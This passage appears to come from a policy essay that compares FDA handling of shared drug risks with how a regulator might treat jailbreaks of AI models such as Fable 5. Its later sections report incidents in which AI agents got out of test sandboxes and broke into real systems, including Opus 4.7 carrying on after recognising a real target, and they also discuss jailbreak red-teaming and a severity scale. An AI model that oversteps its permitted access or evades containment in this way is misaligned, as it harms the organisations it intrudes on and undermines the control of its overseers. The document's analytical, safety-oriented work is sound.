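These results do not give a clear ranking of the drugs. Celebrex had the highest ratio in the table in APC but almost no effect in PreSAP, a nearly identical trial in which patients took the same total daily dose as APC's lower-dose group. Two long trials of Vioxx in patients with early Alzheimer's disease found no significant difference from placebo. Nobody had run a long-term trial of Bextra, and the bypass patients were a special case because surgery itself strains the heart's blood vessels.

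Comparisons with older painkillers were no clearer. Only VIGOR plainly showed a COX-2 inhibitor doing worse than an older drug, and it used a dose of Vioxx that the label did not recommend for long-term use. TARGET, a trial of about 18,000 patients, shows how unstable event rates could be. It compared lumiracoxib, a COX-2 inhibitor not yet on the US market, with naproxen in one half of the trial and with ibuprofen in the other. Patients taking lumiracoxib had 1.1 serious events per 100 patient-years in the naproxen half and 0.58 in the ibuprofen half. The rate for the same drug at the same dose thus differed by a factor of almost two, possibly because of how the researchers assigned patients to the two halves.

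Jenkins and Seligman concluded that all three drugs raised cardiovascular risk compared with placebo, but that the evidence was not enough to rank them or show that they were worse than older NSAIDs. They recommended treating the risk as a "class effect", shared by every NSAID until long-term trials showed otherwise. They exempted only aspirin, because large trials had shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes in some patients. Any other drug would need evidence of the same quality to be exempted.

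The FDA's decision to include older painkillers such as ibuprofen in the warning was bold, because they had been on sale for decades without an obvious problem. But heart attacks are common, so doctors who report side effects to the FDA would not notice a small increase. The FDA also included the older drugs because a warning only about COX-2 inhibitors would have led many patients to switch to them, believing they had avoided the danger. Similarly, if a regulator withdraws one AI model for a flaw that all of them share, that model's users may wrongly believe they can avoid the flaw by switching to another.

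The FDA therefore put a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on all prescription NSAIDs and asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, which Pfizer did. Jenkins and Seligman wrote that Bextra's heart risk alone would not have justified withdrawal, because no data showed that Bextra was worse than other NSAIDs. But Bextra also caused rare and sometimes fatal skin reactions, apparently more often than other COX-2 inhibitors, and the FDA had received seven reports of deaths. Doctors could not predict which patients would react, and no study had shown that Bextra did anything that other painkillers could not. Celebrex had no comparable extra danger, so it stayed on sale with a warning that cited the APC trial.

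Another painkiller, Toradol, already had a boxed warning limiting it to five days' use, but it was the only NSAID that doctors could inject for pain. The officials considered this a good reason to keep it. The availability of more than 20 other NSAIDs counted against Bextra. Whether a product's risk is acceptable may thus depend on what else is on the market.

The rheumatologists on the FDA's advisory committees objected to this reasoning. They thought doctors and patients should learn of Bextra's risks and decide for themselves, since people respond differently to painkillers. The argument has some force, and Jenkins and Seligman accepted a version of it when they defended keeping a range of NSAIDs on sale. It is much weaker for AI models. A patient who reads a boxed warning and takes the drug gets the pain relief and also bears the risk. Someone who jailbreaks a model usually intends to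 harm other people, and warning the user would not protect those people.

The FDA's public notice about Bextra listed the lack of adequate cardiovascular data first among the reasons for withdrawal. Most older NSAIDs had no long-term placebo trials either, yet they received only a warning. Bextra was treated differently because of its skin reactions, but the notice could leave readers thinking that the other drugs had the cardiovascular data Bextra lacked.

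The committees had voted 31 to 1 that Celebrex should stay on the market and 17 to 13, with two abstentions, that Bextra should. Managed Healthcare Executive, a trade magazine, cited a New York Times report that ten of the voting members had recently consulted for the makers. According to Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, the committees would have recommended withdrawing both Bextra and Vioxx without the votes of members with company ties. Without those ten members, Celebrex would still have had at least 21 votes in favor and at most one against. The Bextra vote was close enough that they could have decided it, and the FDA was right to give it limited weight.

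Vioxx never returned to the market, though the committees narrowly voted that its benefits could justify its sale. Jenkins and Seligman wanted any return to require a new application and a public review, partly because some experts suspected that Vioxx raised blood pressure and caused heart failure more than its rivals did. So Merck's own decision to stop selling Vioxx was a large part of why Celebrex stayed on the market and Vioxx did not.

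The officials also asked for a long-term trial comparing Celebrex with older painkillers. That trial, called PRECISION, was published in 2016. About 24,000 arthritis patients at raised risk of heart disease took Celebrex, naproxen or ibuprofen. Over the whole study, 2.3% of the Celebrex group died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 2.5% on naproxen and 2.7% on ibuprofen. Celebrex was therefore no worse than the older drugs on this measure, which supports the FDA's refusal to single it out.

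More than two-thirds of the patients in PRECISION stopped taking their assigned drug before the end, which tends to hide differences between drugs. Most of the Celebrex group took about 200 mg a day, whereas the patients in APC took 400 or 800 mg. The study had no placebo group, so it could not show that any of the three drugs was safe for the heart. The results also came eleven years after the FDA had to decide. Jenkins and Seligman had foreseen the delay, and wrote that the agency could not wait for trials that had not yet begun.

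### A limit for contaminated drugs

In June 2018 the FDA learned of a shared risk that came from the way companies made a drug, whereas the cardiovascular risk of NSAIDs came from the drugs themselves. Valsartan, a common treatment for high blood pressure, contained N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which causes cancer in animals and probably in people. NDMA is a nitrosamine, one of a family of chemicals that can form when amines react with nitrous acid. Cured meat and some drinking water also contain small amounts of nitrosamines.

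The FDA believed that the NDMA came from manufacturing changes at Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceuticals, a Chinese company that supplied valsartan's active ingredient to several tablet makers. Some tablets may have contained NDMA for four years. Hetero Labs in India used a similar process and also had NDMA contamination, at a lower level. The industry thus shared both a faulty ingredient and a faulty method, and the method could turn up in factories that had no dealings with one another.

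The FDA had to decide how much NDMA was too much. Its method, which the FDA's *Control of Nitrosamine Impurities in Human Drugs* (2024) explains, starts from the daily dose that gives tumours to half of a group of laboratory animals. For rats, that dose is 0.0959 mg per kilogram of body weight. An animal on that dose has a 1 in 2 risk of a tumour. The FDA accepts an added lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 50,000 times smaller, and assumes that the risk falls in proportion to the dose. It therefore divides the rat dose by 50,000 and multiplies by an assumed body weight of 50 kg:

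0.0959 mg/kg per day ÷ 50,000 × 50 kg = 0.0000959 mg per day

The daily limit for NDMA is about 96 nanograms (ng), or billionths of a gram. A person could take in that much every day for 70 years before reaching the accepted risk.

The calculation depends on several cautious choices. The equivalent dose for mice, 0.189 mg per kilogram, would give a limit of 189 ng, but the FDA uses the lower figure from rats. The calculation also assumes that risk falls in a straight line from very high doses to tiny ones, a convention that no experiment on a practical scale could confirm. The limit is a rule for treating products consistently, and a tablet slightly above it is hardly more dangerous than one slightly below.

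The permitted concentration depends on how much of the drug a patient takes. The highest daily dose of valsartan is 320 mg:

96 ng ÷ 320 mg = 0.3 ng per mg

A milligram contains a million nanograms, so this is 0.3 parts per million (ppm). Candesartan, a related drug with a maximum dose of 32 mg, may contain up to 3 ppm, while eprosartan, at 800 mg, may contain up to 0.12 ppm. The concentration limits differ by a factor of 25, but each holds the patient's daily intake of NDMA to 96 ng.

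Many valsartan tablets contained far more NDMA than the daily limit. The FDA's *Laboratory analysis of valsartan products* lists 13,180 to 20,190 ng, up to about 210 times the limit, in tablets from Prinston, which used Zhejiang Huahai's ingredient. Hetero's tablets had 330 to 440 ng, roughly three to five times the limit. Tests found no NDMA in tablets from Mylan and Aurobindo, but many of those contained NDEA, a related and more potent impurity that the FDA limited to 26.5 ng.

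The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of the recalled valsartan for four years, there might be one additional case of cancer among them. The method used to set the limit gives a similar figure. Taking 210 times the permitted amount for four of 70 years multiplies the accepted risk of 1 in 100,000 by 12, to about 1 in 8,300. The estimate was a worst case, and *FDA Clarifies Impurity Risks From ARB Recalls* (Brennan, 2019) reported the agency's later statement that the vast majority of patients had received much smaller amounts.

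About one American in three develops cancer at some point, so nobody could have identified the extra cases. When Torrent, one of the companies, began recalling its valsartan tablets, it had received no reports of harm. The vehicle cases in the previous section all began with failures that people could see and count. The FDA could act on valsartan without a known victim because it could measure the hazard in each tablet and convert that measurement into a risk.

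A fixed limit also made it easier to treat makers fairly. The FDA published impurity limits for eight blood pressure drugs and said it would recommend recalling any that exceeded them. It did not have to decide which company was worst, and a company could not excuse its tablets by pointing to a rival's. If every maker had exceeded the limit, all of them would have had to act, apart from temporary exceptions that the FDA allowed to avoid shortages.

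### Why some metformin stayed on sale and no ranitidine did

In December 2019 the FDA learned that other countries had found NDMA in metformin, the diabetes drug related to phenformin. Patients take metformin in large doses, so the permitted concentration of NDMA is low. At 2,000 mg a day, the daily limit of 96 ng allows 0.048 ppm, about a sixth of the concentration allowed in valsartan. By February 2020 the FDA had found NDMA in some US samples, but none exceeded the limit. In May, further tests found NDMA above the limit in certain batches of the extended-release form.

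The FDA asked the makers of those batches to recall them. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that Apotex and Amneal recalled all their batches of extended-release metformin, Teva recalled 14, and Marksans and Lupin recalled one each. Other companies that supplied a significant part of the US market recalled nothing. The FDA had found no NDMA in the ordinary, immediate-release tablets. Testing and recalls continued, and in January 2021 the FDA announced that Nostrum Laboratories was recalling a batch that might exceed the limit.

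The companies all sold metformin, but they used different ingredients and processes, and contamination can vary between makers and between batches from the same maker. The FDA's method could identify the batches with too much NDMA, regardless of the maker's reputation or how many patients it supplied. Recalling all metformin would have taken a standard diabetes treatment from many people whose tablets were clean.

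The FDA at first treated ranitidine, a heartburn drug best known as Zantac, the same way. In 2019 it recommended that makers recall any ranitidine with too much NDMA. Then outside laboratories, and later the agency's own, found that the amount of NDMA increased after the tablets left the factory, even in normal storage and much faster in heat. So a bottle that passed a test when new could fail after months in a warm cupboard.

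On 1 April 2020 the FDA asked every maker to withdraw ranitidine. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug centre, acknowledged in the announcement that many of the samples the agency tested did not have unacceptable levels of NDMA. But the agency did not know how, or for how long, a given bottle had been stored. It had found no NDMA in its tests of famotidine, cimetidine and three other heartburn drugs, so patients could easily switch.

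A limit protects people only if the product they use still resembles the one that passed the test. Ranitidine did not meet this condition, and an AI model's safeguards can fail to meet it too. They may pass every test before release and fail later, when users find new ways around them. The developer can correct the model after release, but a drug company cannot correct tablets already in a patient's cupboard.

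Ranitidine returned after five years. The FDA (2025) approved a reformulated version in November 2025 after reviewing its safety and manufacturing. Patients must keep the tablets in the original bottle with its drying agent and throw away any left 90 days after opening it. The approval went to one company, VKT Pharma, according to an FDA bulletin, so other makers could not simply resume selling the old product.

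### The limits in 2025 and 2026

The FDA now asks makers of all chemically synthesised drugs to check whether nitrosamines could form in their products, to test wherever they find a risk and to report the changes they make. Much of the recent work concerns nitrosamines that form from the drug molecule itself. Researchers have never tested most of these in animals, so the FDA uses their chemical structure to predict how potent they are. It then sets limits between 26.5 and 1,500 ng a day based on these predictions.

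The FDA's *CDER Nitrosamine Impurity Acceptable Intake Limits*, whose list of temporary exceptions dates from February 2026, still sets the limit for NDMA at 96 ng. In February 2019 the FDA set the same limit for another impurity, NMBA, and Torrent and Camber soon recalled about 200 batches of losartan, a relative of valsartan, that exceeded it. By May 2025 the FDA had raised the NMBA limit to 1,500 ng, so some of the recalled batches may have met the present standard.

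This is a weakness of setting a number early, though not a strong reason to avoid it. For the 2019 limit, the FDA used the figure for a better-studied chemical, and it could later correct the limit for every maker at once. A published number is also easier to correct than an unpublished judgement, because outsiders can see how the regulator reached it.

The FDA asked companies to finish testing for nitrosamines related to the drug molecule, and to submit any changes, by 1 August 2025. In June 2025 it acknowledged that not every company could meet that deadline, since some would have to reformulate their products. It gave them more time to submit the changes but still asked for a progress report by August, with test results and an estimate of when they would finish.

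### Three patterns

The FDA has responded to shared risks by removing the worst drugs in a class, applying one limit to every manufacturer, or removing the whole class. Its choice has depended largely on what it could measure and what patients could use instead.

Regulators remove the worst products in a class only when there is a real difference between them and the rest. Troglitazone and Bextra left the market because each had an extra danger and no benefit to offset it. In 2019 the FDA asked one company to recall its textured breast implants while rivals' textured implants stayed on sale. When the FDA could not find a difference, as with the heart risk of NSAIDs, it warned about the whole class. If test results supported David Sacks's argument that Fable 5 was more dangerous than its rivals when its safeguards failed, recalling it alone would fit the pattern of the earlier removals. Without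 such results, the NSAID warnings would be the closer precedent, and the government would have to treat the flaw as common to all the leading models.

To set one limit for every maker, regulators need a quantity that inspectors can measure in each product and link to a level of harm. They had this for NDMA, but they have no comparable unit for jailbreaks. The common severity scale that Anthropic began drafting with other companies could supply part of one. It would describe what a jailbreak unlocks, but a regulator would still have to estimate how often people would use it and how much damage they would do. The nitrosamine limits suggest that a rough estimate is enough to start with, provided the regulator publishes its reasoning and revises the number.

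Removing the whole class is the harshest of the three, and the FDA had two good reasons to do it to ranitidine. No maker could show that its tablets would stay below the limit, and patients had other drugs for the same complaint. Similarly, no AI developer can rule out a new jailbreak. Whether users would have substitutes depends largely on how a regulator defines the class. Withdrawing all language models would leave no real substitute, but withdrawing only those above a certain level of capability would leave weaker models that are good enough for many tasks and would expose less when jailbroken. Ranitidine's return also suggests that a regulator could readmit the first developer to solve the problem while the others remained off the market.

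## Evidence that one AI model has a dangerous flaw

Nobody can measure the danger of an AI model as directly as chemists could measure the NDMA in a valsartan tablet. A regulator has to infer it from demonstrations by people who got past the safeguards, tests of how much effort that took, trials of how much the model helps an attacker, and records of harm in use. In the dispute over Fable 5, the public evidence was mainly one demonstration.

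### What a demonstration proves

A successful jailbreak proves that the safeguards can fail, and a regulator may need no further evidence if the output is dangerous enough. But it does not show how often they fail, because a method that works every time can produce the same transcript as one that worked once in 10,000 tries. When Amazon's finding became public, it did not include how many prompts its researchers had tried or how often the successful ones worked.

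People also report successful jailbreaks but not failed attempts, so the number of reports depends heavily on how many people are trying. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks through the reporting service HackerOne. The number of reports could therefore rise even as the model becomes harder to break, much as complaints about X-cars multiplied after the television broadcast.

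In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on other developers' models. Running the same prompts 1,000 times would show officials how reliably those prompts work, but not how many other prompts also work or whether the answers would help anyone. For example, if a model listed twenty supposed weaknesses in a program and only two were real, an attacker who could identify those two might not need the model.

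### Counting failed attacks

Red-team testing is a deliberate attempt to break a model, usually by people the developer has hired or invited. If the testers record their effort, even failed attempts are informative. According to Hayum, 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours had produced no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's defences by January 2026.

Statisticians have a simple way to interpret such a run of failures, called the rule of three. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5%, a conventional cut-off, gives the highest success rate that is still plausible after n failures:

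(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. After 198,000 failures, the success rate is probably below 3 in 198,000, or about 1 in 66,000.

That figure doesn't measure the risk from attackers, because the rule of three assumes prompts drawn at random from the same pool the testers used, and attackers learn from each refusal and change their next attempt. A lock with six dials of ten digits has a million combinations, so a burglar guessing at random could easily fail 198,000 times, but a burglar who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 60 tries.

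Jailbreaking changed in a similar way within weeks of Anthropic's result. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed an automated method that improves its attacks using only a model's responses. In April AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. GPT-5.5 had different safeguards from the ones Anthropic had tested, so the two figures don't fairly compare the companies. But Hayum, citing Anthropic's release documents, also reports that AISI jailbroke Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended the jailbreak within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

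The most useful result of a red-team test is how long a team of known skill, using the best current methods, took to succeed for the first time. This time is an estimate of the effort an attack requires, and it needs updating whenever the methods improve. The 1,700-hour figure was good evidence about the attacks available in January but poor evidence about those available in June.

Automated testing can try far more attacks than people can and reveal where a model is weak. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Software generated hundreds of thousands of attempts, and a panel of three AI models judged every apparent success by majority vote. Both models resisted most attacks, but Franco concluded that overall averages understated how much got through. A regulator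 should therefore ask for results by type of harm, since a low average can hide a category where the safeguards are weak. Even detailed results only count harmful answers and do not measure how much additional harm those answers cause.

### Measuring what an attacker gains

Capability gain is how much more a flaw lets a user do than other available tools already allow. A controlled trial is the most direct way to measure it. Researchers give people of similar skill the same task, randomly assign them to either the jailbroken model or the tools they would otherwise use, and compare how many finish and how long they take. A difference between the groups shows that the model caused the gain, which neither a demonstration nor a red-team test can show.

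Such a trial is slow, and its result applies only to the people and tasks included. The result also goes out of date. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes the same point about any fixed threshold for cyber capability, because a skill that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice.

Anthropic ran a quicker test of capability gain by comparing Fable 5 with other public models, which matched it on the tasks in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If these results are right, Amazon's researchers obtained nothing that was hard to get elsewhere.

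Amazon's tasks were easy enough for weaker models, so success on them is little evidence of what Fable 5 would have done with harder ones. The bypass could still yield more than those tasks showed. The decisive experiment would be to use the same bypass on vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and other public models cannot. Anthropic says that the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the detailed results it published cover only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

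Alex Stamos, who organised the open letter against the order and works for an AI security company, told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that Amazon got Fable 5 to find individual flaws and write individual demonstrations. Amazon did not claim to have made the model search a huge code base for hours and then write complete working attacks, which Stamos considers the real strength of Mythos. This is good evidence that the demonstration was modest, though Amazon may not have tried to go further.

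### Harm in use

Recorded harm is the most persuasive evidence that a flaw is dangerous, because it shows that the flaw matters outside a laboratory. It is also the last kind of evidence to appear. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the government acted, so the lack of reported victims was little evidence that the model was safe.

Even after years of use, the record of a model's misuse would be incomplete. Anthropic studied how attackers use AI by analysing 832 cases from accounts it had banned. It left out bans with too little detail to assess, so the cases can show how attackers work but not how common such misuse is. Developers can also ban only the accounts whose misuse they notice. When an attack succeeds, investigators have to decide whether the model made it possible or only saved a capable criminal some time.

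### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been preparing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale covers only cybersecurity and rates a jailbreak by what it gives an attacker and how quickly others could use it. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

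An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the points. The point ranges below come from *Anthropic造了套AI越狱「刑法」！你的请求，四种死法* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news outlet 新智元.

| Axis | Points | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0–4 | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
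| Breadth | 0–2 | Works on a single vulnerability | Works across many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | 0–2 | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on a single prompt |
| Discoverability | 0–2 | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

The first and third axes are easy to confuse. Capability gain measures whether the output would help an expert hacker or only a novice. Ease of weaponisation is about skill in using language models, and depends on how much prompting it takes to turn a known jailbreak into an attack.

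The total score runs from 0 to 10. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Without this rule, a public prompt that worked immediately on every kind of attack would score six points even if it provided nothing beyond what is in a textbook. If capability gain is above zero, the total sets a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include an output that is alarming in itself, a flaw that developers cannot fix soon, and a combination with other known flaws that makes the risk much worse.

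Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. It imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find the flaw just before then, when no other tool could. The jailbreak scores CJS-4 if an ordinary user stumbles on it, but CJS-2 if it takes a specialist using elaborate prompts. Either jailbreak would score CJS-0 today, because any scanner can now detect Log4Shell and the capability gain is therefore zero.

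The CJS-2 score looks too low. Anthropic's example of an output that could justify raising the level is a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software. Log4Shell fit that description in 2021. An assessor following the draft would have good grounds to raise the score, so two careful assessors could still disagree about a serious case.

### Scoring the Fable 5 bypass

According to Anthropic, weaker models could do everything described in Amazon's report. If so, the capability gain is zero, scoring stops, and the bypass is rated CJS-0. The 新智元 article gives the same score and concludes that the model did not need to go offline.

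The government has published no technical description, so its version has to come from David Sacks's argument that Fable 5 was Mythos with guardrails. If the bypass removed the guardrails, it gave access to a model that Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. That scores four points for capability gain. Removing the guardrails altogether would also allow many kinds of attack, which scores two points for breadth.

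There is little public evidence about the remaining axes. If Katie Moussouris is right that the prompts were ordinary defensive requests (also quoted in Willison, 2026), using the bypass took little skill with language models. An assessor who believed that the bypass gave access to Mythos could then give the full two points for ease of weaponisation. One point is fairer for what Amazon actually obtained, because a person would still have had to turn individual flaws into a working attack.

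The draft's discoverability scores can conflict. A jailbreak that is very easy to find scores two, and one that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero. Amazon's bypass may have fit both descriptions, because it used ordinary requests and Amazon reported it privately.

The table adds a middle case, in which Amazon's results were as modest as Stamos says but other public models could not have matched them.

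| Axis | Anthropic's description | Middle case | Government's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 1–2 | 4 |
| Breadth | Not scored | 1 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | 1 | 2 |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| Total | CJS-0 by the stop rule | 3–6 | 8–10 |

The two sides' descriptions thus put the same event at opposite ends of the scale, almost entirely because they differ on capability gain. Testers can therefore settle the dispute over whether the bypass was "serious" by measuring how much capability it unlocked. The public evidence favours a score at or near Anthropic's, since nothing published about Amazon's results suggests that the bypass unlocked all of Mythos's capabilities.

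The AISI jailbreak might well score higher than Amazon's. It extended to long tasks, which suggests more breadth, although its discoverability score would stay at zero because finding it took AISI's expertise and AISI reported it privately. There is no figure for its capability gain, and a regulator that wanted to make a case against Fable 5 would have done better to start by establishing one.

### Who wrote the scale, and what critics say

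Anthropic led the drafting less than three weeks after the government had switched off the company's best product. Its partners include companies that sell rival models, and all of them would benefit from a scale that rarely justified a withdrawal. The stop rule in particular turns Anthropic's main defence, that other models could do the same, into a scoring principle. As the 新智元 article argues, Anthropic both wrote the rules and benefits most from them.

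Treating already available capabilities as low in severity is still reasonable. Hayum's scheme, which appeared before the CJS draft, does the same. Its four axes are how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it survives in long conversations and autonomous tasks, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people could obtain or repeat the technique. The CJS draft has no separate axis for long autonomous tasks. This omission matters because much of the concern about Mythos is that it can work for hours without help.

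The most developed criticism comes from Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and Anthropic cites it as a precedent for CJS. The article argues that CVSS misled many organisations because it rates a flaw without accounting for whether attackers are using it or what the affected system controls. The US cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal bodies on CVSS scores. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot and a jailbroken agent with control of a company's servers could get the same CJS score, though the second is far more dangerous.

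The same article warns that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility, and suggests that a body such as OWASP, a non-profit software security organisation, should own it. The author also has a stake in the matter, having helped to found OWASP's competing system for scoring AI vulnerabilities. The advice is still sound, because a regulator could hardly defend a recall, or a refusal to order one, with a score that the model's maker had helped to define.

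The scale also does not set a level at which a model should be withdrawn from the market. Anthropic promises to start mitigating the most severe jailbreaks immediately, such as any that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. In late November 2026, Anthropic still described the scale as an early draft.

### When the model itself causes the harm

Jailbreak scores measure how a model responds to an attacker, but a model can also act dangerously without one. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their models, working as agents during security tests, entered other organisations' computer systems although nobody had asked them to attack those organisations.

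In the larger incident, in July, OpenAI's agents got out of test environments that should have isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained limited private data and credentials for some internal services from Hugging Face, and gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI, but the incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

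The model most responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so there was no product to recall. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for the test. It quarantined the model and delayed its most advanced training runs.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs a model had entered real systems, belonging to three organisations. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

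- Opus 4.7 entered one company's systems in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In every run it recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, and gained access to a security company through one of them. It had considered that the systems might be real and talked itself out of the idea.
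- An internal research model compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic thinks these were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, since the models had been misinformed. That is plausible for the run that ended when the model noticed the truth, but much less convincing for Opus 4.7, which knew the truth and continued. OpenAI was more critical of itself. It traced its agents' behaviour partly to training, in which cheating on tasks had become more common and had sometimes been rewarded, and it called the incident a "warning shot".

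In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing such incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic also reran the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and found that the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully much less often than Mythos 5, but still at "concerning rates". The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

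The rule of three works better for a simulation like this one than for a jailbreak test, because no attacker in the simulation adapts to the model's answers. If a model behaved well in 3,000 runs of a fixed scenario, its failure rate there would probably be below 1 in 1,000. This estimate holds only if the runs are independent, and OpenAI's agents had shared discoveries between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The model must also behave in the test as it would in real use, which is doubtful for models that comment on whether their surroundings are real.

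### How many incidents would resemble a vehicle defect

Anthropic's models failed in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The wheels in the 1975 GM case failed more often than that per wheel sold, but the rates should be compared per use, since one model handles a vast number of tasks. The projected wheel failures come to about one for every 133 trucks. If each truck made 10,000 trips in its life, that would be one failure in 1.3 million trips, and Anthropic's models would have failed more than 50 times as often per run as the wheels did per trip.

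This comparison is too harsh in one respect. The Wheels test concerns failures in normal operation, whereas the runs were hacking exercises without the safeguards that customers get. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

In another respect, the comparison is too favorable to the models. Most of the 141,006 runs may never have reached a real outside system, just as most air bag inflators never fire. The relevant rate is the share of models that attacked when they had the chance, but Anthropic does not report how many runs reached a real system and did not attack it.

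The severity of failures matters as much as their number. Customers can tolerate an agent that rarely deletes the wrong file. But an agent that breaks into a stranger's network has escaped its user's control, much as a driver loses control of a car when the steering breaks, as in Pitman Arms. The court in that case did not wait for injuries, and a regulator need not wait for an intrusion to cause serious damage.

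On that reasoning, a handful of intrusions would justify a recall if a released model caused them during ordinary work for unrelated customers, with its usual safeguards on, and testers could reproduce the behaviour. One intrusion might be enough if the behaviour were easy to reproduce. A customer's mistakes in setting up the software should excuse the maker only if they were far outside normal practice, since ordinary mistakes are as foreseeable as drivers overloading a pickup.

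The incidents of 2026 do not meet that standard. They are strong evidence that several models will attack real systems when nothing stops them, but only weak evidence that the products on sale do so. Opus 4.7 comes closest to meeting it, because it was a released model and failed the same way in all four runs, but those runs all used the same faulty test. Four similar failures in a customer's office would have been much stronger evidence.

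A regulator should also be wary of ranking developers by the incidents they disclose, because a developer that never searches its records will have nothing to disclose. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's review had not noticed the intrusion, and Anthropic had not reached the third, so without the review the incidents might have stayed unknown. In September OpenAI reported six more cases of concerning or unauthorised behaviour by its models and said it would publish such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Incident counts would be comparable only if every developer had to search in the same way and publish how many runs it checked.

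## Testing whether other developers' models share the flaw

Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5 was that rival models could already do what the bypass allowed. Testers can check such a claim by giving several models the same tasks, spending equal effort on each model, and comparing how often the models fail and how much harm the failures could do. The brake tests in the X-cars case were this kind of comparison.

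### Equal effort on every model

The quickest method is to try the prompts that broke one model on the others. This makes the first model look worse by comparison than it is, because models tend to fail on different prompts.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether separately trained models are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then teach it to refuse harmful requests. The researchers did three pretraining runs on each of 25 bodies of text, varying only the random starting point and the order of the data. They then made two safety-trained versions of each of the 75 pretrained models, using the same safety training, and put 3,212 jailbreak prompts to each of the resulting 150 models 20 times. Two models from the same pretraining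 run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. For models from separate runs on the same text, the correlation fell to 0.811. The most effective of 91 attack templates for one model was also the most effective for a separately pretrained one in only 27% of pairs.

The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model still worked about 93% as often on another model pretrained separately on the same text. One prompt failing on a rival model is therefore weak evidence that the rival is safe, but hundreds failing would be stronger evidence. These models were small and had identical safety training, though, and models from different companies probably differ more.

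In a fair test, testers of similar skill search each model separately for weaknesses, with the same hours, budget and access. They should not know which developer's model they are attacking.

Regulators also have to decide which version of the product to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the AI newsletter The Batch, points out that a score for Fable 5 without its classifiers describes a model the public cannot use, while a score with them can change whenever Anthropic adjusts them. Regulators need the score with classifiers to know what users can get today, and the score without them to know what users could get if the classifiers failed, which was David Sacks's concern.

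Publishing such results doesn't have to help attackers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) proposes that public reports could give overall results, the versions tested, broad types of attack, scoring methods, uncertainty and sanitised examples. Commerce could have released this information about Fable 5 without revealing the bypass.

### Anthropic's reproduction test

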